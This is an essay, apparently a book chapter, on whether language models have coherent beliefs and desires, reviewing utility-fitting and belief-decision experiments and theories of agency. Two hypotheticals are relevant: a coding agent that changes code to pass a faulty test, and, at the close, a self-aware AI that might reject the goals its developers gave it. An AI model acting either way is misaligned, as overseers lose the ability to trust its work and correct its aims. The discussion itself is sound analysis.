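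Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the opposite reply, that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, whichever character it plays. It might then say different things in different sessions without believing them. This is possible, but almost any response might please someone. Unless we can say what would count against this explanation, we are like Lewis's interpreter, who could always say that Karl wanted to walk into the wall.

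Some evidence suggests that the different characters a language model plays share dispositions. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports experiments in which language models played characters in simulated stories and made choices with consequences. At each decision, the researchers also removed the character's description to see what the model would do by default. In about three out of four choices, the default action was one the character could accept. When it wasn't, the model was more cautious than the character.

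A character can therefore seem to follow its own desires mainly because they favor actions the model would have taken anyway. The characters' shared caution is better evidence of a disposition in the model than a general wish to please would be, because it predicts what the characters will avoid. The caution may not be a desire, since fine-tuning might just make bold actions less likely. We could test this by checking whether the caution responds to beliefs, for instance whether it disappears when the model has good evidence that a bold action is safe.

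What counts as self-defeating also depends on what we take the agent to be. Suppose one session of a coding agent writes a set of tests, and the next session, knowing nothing about them, deletes them to tidy up the project. If each session is a separate agent, neither has defeated its own purposes. If the underlying model is the agent, it has undone its own work. If the agent is the whole program, including its files and memory, we can ask why it kept no record of what the tests were for.

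## Experiments on the consistency of language models

Goldstein imagines a model that prefers the beach to the city, the city to the mountains and the mountains to the beach. Researchers have given real language models similar choices, and have also checked whether the models' choices fit their answers about what is likely.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. To control for order, they asked about each pair both ways round and combined the answers into a percentage.

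They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these percentages. In the statistical model they used, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one question to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) ÷ √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)]

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

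Suppose a parrot, a kite and a lamp have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair, and the formula predicts these choices:

- parrot over kite: Φ(1) = 84%
- kite over lamp: Φ(0.5) = 69%
- parrot over lamp: Φ(1.5) = 93%

If a language model made the first two choices at these rates but usually chose the lamp over the parrot, its preferences would go in a circle, like those of Davidson's tenant, and no utilities would fit them. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model's preferences are consistent with each other.

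The fit improved as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce circles in 25% of them, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The more capable models were also more decisive, as we would expect if their probabilities were less spread out over rival rankings. So the circles that Goldstein describes seem to be rare in large models, at least for questions like these.

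Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models' preferences fit their beliefs about which situations lead to which outcomes. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In one, the first situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the situations at 7 and 2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models were not simply giving every starting situation a middling value.

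These answers are some evidence of means-end belief, but none of them had consequences. The closest the models came to making a practical choice was answering open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is a modest link between what a model prefers and what it says it would do, and the choices were still hypothetical.

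### Changing the format of the question

*Utility Engineering* reports that the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that requiring the model to choose contributed to this result.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries in pairs. When they gave it four possible answers, all of which favoured one country or the other, it ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair.

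This doesn't show that the ranking was meaningless. Someone who says he has no preference between tea and coffee may still take tea whenever he has to choose, and we might suspect he slightly prefers it. GPT-4o may also say "No preference" because its developers rewarded it for treating people equally. But a slight leaning that appears only when the model must break a tie is very different from a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one. A more informative test would offer ten American lives against one Japanese life and still allow a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues also averaged the model's ratings instead of calculating rates of exchange, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly.

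Their other experiments used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in one's life. Sometimes they listed the answers from "Very important" down, and sometimes in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the replies by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries.

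In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters in each pair to express opposite values, for example individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before a rating strongly affected how the models judged a long-term outlook against a short-term one (an effect size of 0.77), but hardly affected how they judged attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). For some values, the judgments also depended on whether the researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

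Some of these changes are substantive. People may also change their minds when they have to give reasons, and a career coach may care about different things from a hiring manager. A change of answer when the list is reversed is better evidence of instability, because reversing the options doesn't change the question.

The two groups' results are compatible, because *Utility Engineering* provides evidence on whether a model's preferences fit each other within one format, while Khan and colleagues tested whether the preferences survive a change of format. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over the kite 90% of the time when the parrot comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Mazeika and colleagues would average the two orders and record a preference of 70%, and these averages could form a very orderly ranking. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a preference that fluctuates.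 But an agent acts on one occasion at a time, and on any one occasion this model's choice may depend on which option was mentioned first. A desire that disappears when the options are reversed would be of little use in explaining what a model does in other situations.

### From stated probabilities to decisions

Neither of these studies directly compares a belief with a choice that should depend on it. An earlier experiment by Pal and colleagues tested whether language models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, but it lacked a general account of how closely beliefs and bets should match. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give such an account in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

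Researchers gave language models descriptions of patients in four medical settings. In one conversation they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation they asked it what to do. The second conversation did not include the model's earlier answer, so the model couldn't adjust its decision to match.

A doctor's decision, like Lena's choice of the cinema, can fit several combinations of belief and desire. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and orders no test, it may put great weight on avoiding needless tests. Yamin and colleagues therefore make no assumption about how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis or a needless test. They ask whether *any* roughly rational agent could have held the stated beliefs and made the same decisions. Such an agent has to meet two conditions.

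The first is that the stated probability must reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the agent's decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and orders a test for 50 of them. If 20 of the tested patients turn out to be ill, and only 10 of the others, the model's decisions reflected information about who was ill that its stated probabilities left out.

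The second condition is that decisions must change in a suitable direction as the stated probability rises. With only two options, a model that treats some patients should treat more of them as the probability of illness rises. With three, the middle option may become more common and then less common again. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number, *d*, for how much better it is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. For example, *d* might be 0 for sending the patient home, 0.5 for a test and 1 for treatment.

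| Stated probability of illness | Sent home | Tested | Treated | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The average rises throughout, so this imaginary model meets the condition, even though testing becomes more common and then less common. The researchers don't know the true values of *d*, so they search for any values that make the average rise. If no such values exist, no agent of the kind they describe could have made those decisions while believing the stated probabilities.

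These experiments have to restrict what the model may care about. When it decides whether to treat a patient, its preferences can depend on what it does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Otherwise we could explain any decision by saying that the model likes to treat patients who fit that exact description.

The models' stated probabilities did not capture all the information in their decisions, but the shortfall was small for the strongest models. A small shortfall could result from rounding rather than concealment. If a model gives "30%" whenever a more exact figure would be between 26% and 34%, its decisions could reflect differences that the rounded figure leaves out.

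Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, go further by not treating any single answer as the model's belief. They look for one hidden number per case that predicts many different answers about it. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- patients who might have chronic kidney disease
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them secretly has the role of the werewolf
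- social science experiments whose results the model had to predict

For each case, the researchers asked for 16 different responses. Some were estimates of probability, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or vote to eliminate a player. For some decisions, they also said what was at stake, in three equivalent ways. They might tell the model to act if the probability was above one third, say that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet with corresponding odds. If a missed case is twice as bad, the threshold is one third because, at that probability, the expected harm of doing nothing (2 × ⅓) equals the expected harm of acting (1 × ⅔).

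The formula for these decisions is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. If we leave out a constant for any general readiness to act, it is

odds of acting = (odds of the event, according to the hidden number ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

Here β measures how sharply the model's decisions change around the threshold. With a threshold of one third, the odds at the threshold are 0.5, and the formula gives these results:

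| Hidden degree of belief | Chance of acting if β = 1 | Chance of acting if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |

A model with a high β almost always acts when its belief is above the threshold and hardly ever acts when it is below. The stronger models came closer to this pattern.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number from a model's probability answers alone and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put responses in the right order, on which guessing would score 0.5, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of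 one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three domains and applied it to the third, and when they did the same with the three ways of describing the stakes. These results cover recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Terra, from the middle of 2026. The experiments on GPT-4o and its contemporaries can't show whether newer models are as sensitive to the format of a question.

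Smolin and Wilder's experiment bears most directly on whether a belief and a desire combine to produce a choice. As in the experiments that made food worthless to rats, the researchers keep the facts of a case the same and change what is at stake. A capable model's decisions change accordingly. The simple program that stored one number for a lever could not have done this. A language model that responds this way has something that works like a belief, which it can use with different goals.

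But the researchers supplied the goals, so the experiment shows that a model can combine what it takes to be likely with an aim it has just been given, not whether it has lasting aims of its own. Each question was also about a single event that either happened or didn't, which is much simpler than most of what agents have to think about.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that some apparent contradictions may arise because a model's statements and its bets rank cases in the same order but use different numerical scales. A model that says an event is 60% likely, then refuses a bet that would be good at that probability, may still have a settled belief. The researchers found that some less capable models sometimes fit this description, and that the most capable ones contradicted themselves much less often.

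Smolin and Wilder also let a model begin reasoning about a case, made several copies of the conversation at that point, and compared the beliefs of the copies. Beliefs changed appreciably during reasoning. They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of a particular session from those of the underlying model.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Clara's attitudes fitted together on any given day, but she went back and forth between Spanish and the guitar. To find a similar failing in a language model, we would have to compare what it does on different occasions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and asked whether they made the same mistakes each time or different ones.

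They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake.

Suppose two coding agents repeatedly attempt a task with two tests, and each agent passes exactly one test every time. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and compare the scores with a perfect 1 on both tests, each agent's average squared error is 0.5.

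- The first agent always passes test 1 and fails test 2. Its average scores are 1 and 0, so bias² is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the variance is 0. Its error-incoherence is 0%.
- The second agent passes test 1 on half its attempts and test 2 on the other half. Its average score on each test is 0.5, so bias² is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25. Its error-incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a different formula with the same two parts. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

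Harder questions usually take longer, which might explain why longer reasoning comes with more error-incoherence. So the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had more error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may keep going for longer because its reasoning has already become confused.

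The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

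*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post published soon afterwards, objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. It also objects to the paper's definition of incoherence, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post is harsher about the blog article that Hägele and colleagues published with the paper.

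The scoring of programming tasks shows why the objection to the definition is strong. An agent may pass the same test on some attempts and fail it on others.

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

For a single test, the error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. An agent whose pass rate rises from 10% to 90% therefore becomes nine times as "incoherent", although its results are exactly as variable as before. This doesn't undermine the comparison of longer and shorter attempts, because the two groups did about equally well. But it does make a rise in error-incoherence poor evidence that a more capable model has less stable aims.

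One of the researchers replied under the post that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" but keeps the comparison with industrial accidents.

Even with the better name, the measure is little evidence of whether an agent's purpose is stable. An archer whose arrows land all around the bull's-eye is aiming at the same thing every time, and one whose arrows always land a foot to the left may have a bent sight. A coding agent that fails in a different way on each attempt may have been trying to pass the tests throughout. The experiment would bear more directly on Clara's failing if it measured how often an agent undid its own earlier work during a long task.

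### What a measure of goals can show

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that a measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal would show only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system.

Its main target is a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. For example, assuming that a mouse in a maze is pursuing some cheese helps us predict its path if it keeps moving towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

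Some difficulties arise when the mouse can't affect the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about both do as well as possible. The article accepts that technical changes could deal with such cases, for instance by first measuring what a system can do.

It is harder to say which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three predict the same path. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. We can use a measure to distinguish among possible goals only if we specify them in advance, and doing so already decides part of the answer.

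An agent's behavior is harder to predict when other agents are involved. If a second mouse sees the first move away from the cheese, it must judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we need to model what it thinks about the other, including what it thinks the other thinks about it. These calculations soon become unmanageable, so researchers simplify them, and their measurements then depend partly on the simplifications.

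Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems, because the same goal can take many different internal forms. To illustrate this, the article describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then training another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which is hardly a goal in any interesting sense. Mazeika and colleagues had more success when they looked at the activity inside language models rather than the weights. They could predict a model's fitted utilities from its activity while it processed descriptions of outcomes, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

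The article's argument does apply to the fitted utilities themselves. They describe how a model behaves when it must answer "A" or "B", and GPT-4o's answer of "No preference" shows that the results can depend heavily on that requirement. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number is likewise part of a formal model they chose.

However, whether a formal model fits is an objective fact, not the researcher's choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted small models much less well than large ones, and Smolin and Wilder's formula predicted weak models badly. An interpretationist can say that belief and desire consist in objective facts of this kind, while a realist will also want evidence about causes. Both can accept that the fit sometimes leaves open exactly what a system wants, as it did with AlphaZero.

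We can often narrow down which beliefs and desires could explain an agent's behaviour by changing its circumstances. If a coding agent's behaviour fits both a desire for working code and a desire for passing tests, we can give it a faulty test that working code would fail. An agent that wants working code should report the fault, while one that only wants the tests to pass should change the code to satisfy the faulty test.

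## Whether machines should be held to these requirements

Suppose a coding agent reports the faulty test every time, and its choices pass every consistency check researchers can devise. Some philosophers would still deny that it has reasons for what it does, because they think reasons require something more, such as a first-person point of view or goals of one's own. Others would already count much less consistent machines as agents. The two groups disagree about the standard, so more consistency checks won't settle the dispute.

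### One test for people, animals and machines

The simplest argument for holding machines to the belief-desire standard is that we already hold people to it. If a delivery robot takes a letter to the postbox outside the bakery, we can ask whether its map and goal fit together as Ana's belief and desire did. Refusing to ask just because the robot runs on silicon would be arbitrary.

Dung defends part of this argument when he says that a theory of agency should be "origin-neutral". The theory should not rule something out in advance just because engineers built it. If it did, we would have to deny that a machine that worked exactly like a person was an agent. Researchers might still discover that only living things have what agency requires.

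The argument also limits how much coherence we can demand of machines. Most people in the Linda experiment gave incoherent answers, so we can't conclude from a similar lapse that a language model has no beliefs. Hurley's complaint that philosophers ask too much of animals applies to machines too.

But applying the same standard to machines may require different evidence. When a child says she wants to go to the beach, we can usually take her word for it. When a language model says it wants something, that is weaker evidence, because it could produce the same words without wanting anything. Similarly, a doctor may diagnose an illness in an adult by asking where it hurts, but need a blood test to find the same illness in a baby.

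Another argument for the standard is that without it, any device with a target would count as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) mentions motion-sensitive light switches, which respond to their surroundings but don't strike us as having much agency. The belief-desire standard explains why such devices fall short. A thermostat's temperature reading can only switch the heating on or off, so it is a poor candidate for a belief. This argument is weaker than the first, because Dennett attributes a few beliefs to thermostats, and because we might exclude such devices in some other way.

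### When explanations are evidence of agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that anything with free will acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. Control means that its mental states make the difference to its actions. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of his arm if he would still have raised it in similar circumstances with that intention, but would not have raised it without the intention.

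List applies these conditions to people, animals and machines alike. His argument that some AI systems have beliefs and desires runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can explain a system well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, this is good evidence that it has them. In the same way, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.
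2. The fact that we can also describe the system as an algorithm doesn't cancel this evidence. We can describe people as collections of neurons, but we still need beliefs and desires to explain how they vote.
3. We understand what some AI systems do better when we attribute beliefs and goals to them.
4. So we have good reason to think that these systems have beliefs and desires.

Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of beliefs and desires, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He is therefore a realist about beliefs and desires, although he uses an interpretationist test for them.

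List does not think thermostats or chess computers pass the test. We can describe a chess computer as a device that moves from each position to the next by a fixed rule, without saying that it wants anything. But if a system is so complex that such explanations are "practically infeasible", he thinks we may treat it as we treat people.

The weak point is that what is feasible depends on who is explaining. Dennett's Martians can predict people from physics alone, so they would have much less evidence than we do that people are agents. If researchers learned to trace every step inside a language model, the evidence that it was an agent would also shrink, although the model would be the same. List can reply that this would change the evidence without changing whether the model is an agent. But evidence that depends so much on our own limitations is not very good evidence about whether a machine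 is an agent.

Complexity alone is also little reason to attribute wants to something. Nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, but we don't conclude that storms want things, because attributing wants to them doesn't help us predict them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work through its rule in her head either, but attributing wants to it helps her predict that it will protect its queen. List concedes in a footnote that if we have to mention the computer's objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the idea of choice.

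His condition about control suggests a better test. We can change a system's information or its goal and see whether its behaviour changes to suit, as Smolin and Wilder did when they changed the stakes. The result doesn't depend on whether the observer could have explained the system another way.

### Whether intending requires a first-person perspective

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument:

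1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as "I".
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

The second step relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, and endorse, "I shall do it". No name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus can demand that people find the killer of Laius without realizing that he himself is the killer. In support of the third step, Baker says that machines only transform information according to rules, and that no amount of information about someone from the outside guarantees the thought "that's me".

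Berkich replies that we don't have to accept Castañeda's view of intention. Davidson states his conditions for acting for a reason without using "I". Baker could object that the agent must at least believe that *he himself* will get what he wants by acting. Berkich answers that a belief can be about the agent without the agent thinking of himself as "I". He imagines a caveman, Thog, who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the delay would probably get him killed.

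Thog is a weaker example than he seems. Castañeda says intending is a disposition to have the thought, so Thog could intend to climb without stopping to think the words. Baker herself later gave a better example, a dog who wants a bone, knows where she buried it, and digs there. The dog reasons from her own position without any concept of herself. Baker called this a "rudimentary" first-person perspective and reserved the "robust" kind for persons.

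Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. He compares a machine programmed in Baker's sense to a toy car that follows a route fixed by the notches on a plastic disk. But machines can also gather information through sensors and learn by trial and error. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and doesn't claim the rovers were conscious of themselves.

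Baker was still right that agents need some beliefs about themselves. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* recounts John Perry's example of a man who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar, and then realizes that he is the one making the mess. Until he realizes this, his wish to stop the mess gives him no reason to check his own bag. Similarly, an AI system might know that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but not know that it is one of them, and so send none.

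A belief about what "the person with the leaking bag" should do doesn't connect with a desire to act until the agent recognizes that he is that person. This recognition is part of what it takes for beliefs and desires to fit together, not a further demand for self-consciousness. Baker's dog meets this requirement, and we can test whether a machine does by watching how it uses information about itself.

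### Goals that someone else has set

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025) that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They say these systems pursue only the objectives people programmed into them, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

A bacterium did not choose to pursue survival, but that alone does not rule it out as an agent. People are agents, even though they did not choose hunger, the wish to avoid pain, or love for their children.

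People can form new aims based on the desires they start with. Chai and Railton accept that people mostly set the final goals of today's AI systems, which are largely limited to forming sub-goals and plans. They add that nothing in the idea of agency requires this limit.

Formosa and colleagues could answer that what matters is whose interests a goal serves. The bacterium keeps itself alive, while a chess program gains nothing from winning. This difference may affect whether things can go well or badly for a machine, but an agent can have reasons to pursue goals that don't serve its own interests. For example, a woman who leaves her money to a cats' home has a reason for doing so, even though she will be dead when the home receives it.

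They also describe a higher grade of agency, full autonomy, which requires values that are authentically one's own, the ability to reflect on them critically, and a decent range of options. To illustrate the last requirement, they borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others impose the systems' values through training and the systems can't critically revise them.

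The comparison shows that autonomy and having reasons are different things. A woman brought up to believe that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy, but she still cooks dinner at six because she believes he wants it then and she wants to please him. The man in the pit has a reason to save his water if he expects the afternoon to be hotter. If people like these have motivating reasons, a lack of autonomy can't show that a machine has none.

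### Profiles instead of a verdict

Dung objects to any single yes-or-no test. If only people pass, the test can't tell us how a cat differs from a chess program, and if almost everything passes, it can't tell us how either differs from a person. He would grade each system on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** it seeks out or maintains certain states in varied situations, despite disturbances. It scores higher if it chooses actions as a model-based program does, and not from stored habits.
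- **Autonomy:** it can start acting without a prompt. It scores higher if it relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning:** it has learned to do one thing for the sake of something later. It scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that it has beliefs it can combine with different desires and revise in the light of evidence, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

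Dung gives a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness. We can use his definitions to fill in most of the rest of this table.

| | Thermostat | Chess program with hand-written rules | Language agent that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it maintains one temperature | Higher: it compares the positions its moves lead to | Higher, but the wording of a request can alter what it pursues |
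| Autonomy | Minimal: it turns on the heating unprompted but learns nothing | Very little: it waits for a game and learns nothing | Some: it waits for a task, then works alone and can use what it finds |
| Efficacy | High: it warms a real room through the boiler | Low: it affects only a virtual board | Depends on its tools and on how closely people supervise it |
| Planning | None | None, because its programmers wrote the search | Considerable: it divides long tasks into steps |
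| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

Some of these results are strange. The chess program may look many moves ahead, but Dung counts planning only if it is learned, so the program scores nothing for planning. AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself, does better. The thermostat scores higher than the chess program on efficacy. Dung would say that neither of these two has more agency overall, because one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

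A high score for efficacy is little evidence by itself that a system has reasons, and a low score doesn't rule them out. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, plainly have reasons, but Dung notes that they score low on efficacy and high on everything else. Waiting for a prompt doesn't count against having reasons either. Some systems act only when someone prompts them, and List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

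Chai and Railton, in a working paper updated in July 2026, describe "agential profiles" of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They assign low agential profiles to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand drifting in the current may move in much the same pattern as the larva, but it doesn't use anything it detects to get anywhere.

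They use "expectation" to mean combining representations with goals to work out how much each action is worth. Lena did this when she compared the opera with the cinema. So the fit between belief and desire appears in their profile as one capacity, which depends on two of the others. Dung, by contrast, treats his dimensions as largely independent of each other once a system has some minimal goal.

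Profiles describe the differences between systems much better than a single verdict does, but yes-or-no questions remain. Dung says that a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Under intentionality, his profile also includes the question of whether a system acts for reasons. He leaves open whether acting for reasons always requires the ability to reflect on them. If it does, toddlers and most animals never act for reasons, which is the kind of conclusion Hurley resists.

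Neither profile includes a separate grade for coherence, which Shea would require. A language agent could therefore score well on every dimension and still undo one day what it had done the day before.

### Different standards for different purposes

Under the same-test argument, we must use the same standard for people and machines when we ask the same question about them. Different questions can still have different standards. For example, a doctor can find someone fit to drive but not fit to give blood.

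If we want to predict what a system will do, we can apply these requirements loosely. We can sensibly expect a chess program to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, whether or not that is literally a desire. Coherence matters here because it makes predictions more reliable. To judge how dangerous a system might be, Dung suggests looking at its goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning, but finds the relevance of intentionality unclear. A machine that was good at acquiring money and computers could do harm even if it never reflected on its reasons.

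Holding a system responsible requires more than finding that it acts purposefully. List thinks that great apes plausibly have free will, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Similarly, Formosa and colleagues point out that a bear that steals food from campers acts purposefully, but nobody thinks it deserves blame.

Chai and Railton argue that an AI agent could be accountable without having a unified self. Corporations have no single mind, but courts can still hold them accountable by fining them or breaking them up. Chai and Railton imagine a self-driving car that passed every safety test but has an accident while carrying a careful passenger. If neither the manufacturer nor the passenger was at fault, they suggest that we might penalize the system itself by restricting its resources or freedom, and that it could learn from the penalty.

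A corporation, however, keeps its money and records from year to year, and employs people who understand why the court fined it. If an AI agent forgets everything at the end of a session, or its developer replaces it the following month, there may be nothing left that could learn from a penalty. Chai and Railton acknowledge that it can be hard even to identify the responsible agent when several work together and developers keep updating them. Accountability depends more on coherence over time than prediction does, because we can hold an agent to a commitment only if the agent lasts long enough to keep or break it.

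Whether a being has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, is a separate question. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Formosa and colleagues tie it to consciousness, and conclude that a machine could have a limited form of moral agency without our owing it anything. On these views, a machine's lack of coherent desires would not show that we may treat it as we like. A newborn baby, for example, has no plans and few if any beliefs, but it is still wrong to hurt her.

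Some philosophers think agency without consciousness could be enough for moral status. Dung doesn't endorse this view, but he explains which kinds of agency might matter if it were true. A being that plans has long-term interests, which its death would frustrate. A being that also reflects on its interests and endorses them can care about them. Coherence would matter more on this view, because it would be hard to say what was in a being's interests if its goals changed from minute to minute.

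*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* sets a higher standard still. It argues that to be a person, an AI system must be an agent, understand that others have minds and communicate with them, and be self-aware. Self-awareness has four parts: knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, learning about oneself by introspection, and being able to examine and change one's goals. The paper found the evidence about the systems of its time inconclusive. Language models beat people on some tests of understanding other minds, for instance, but their results depended heavily on wording. It identified no tests of whether a model could examine and change its goals.

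These conditions are too strict to serve as a general test for how we should treat machines. The law protects animals that are not persons in this sense, and corporations can own property and sign contracts without being self-aware. But an AI system that met all the conditions could examine the goals its developers had given it, which Formosa and colleagues say current systems cannot do, and it might decide that it did not want to keep them.
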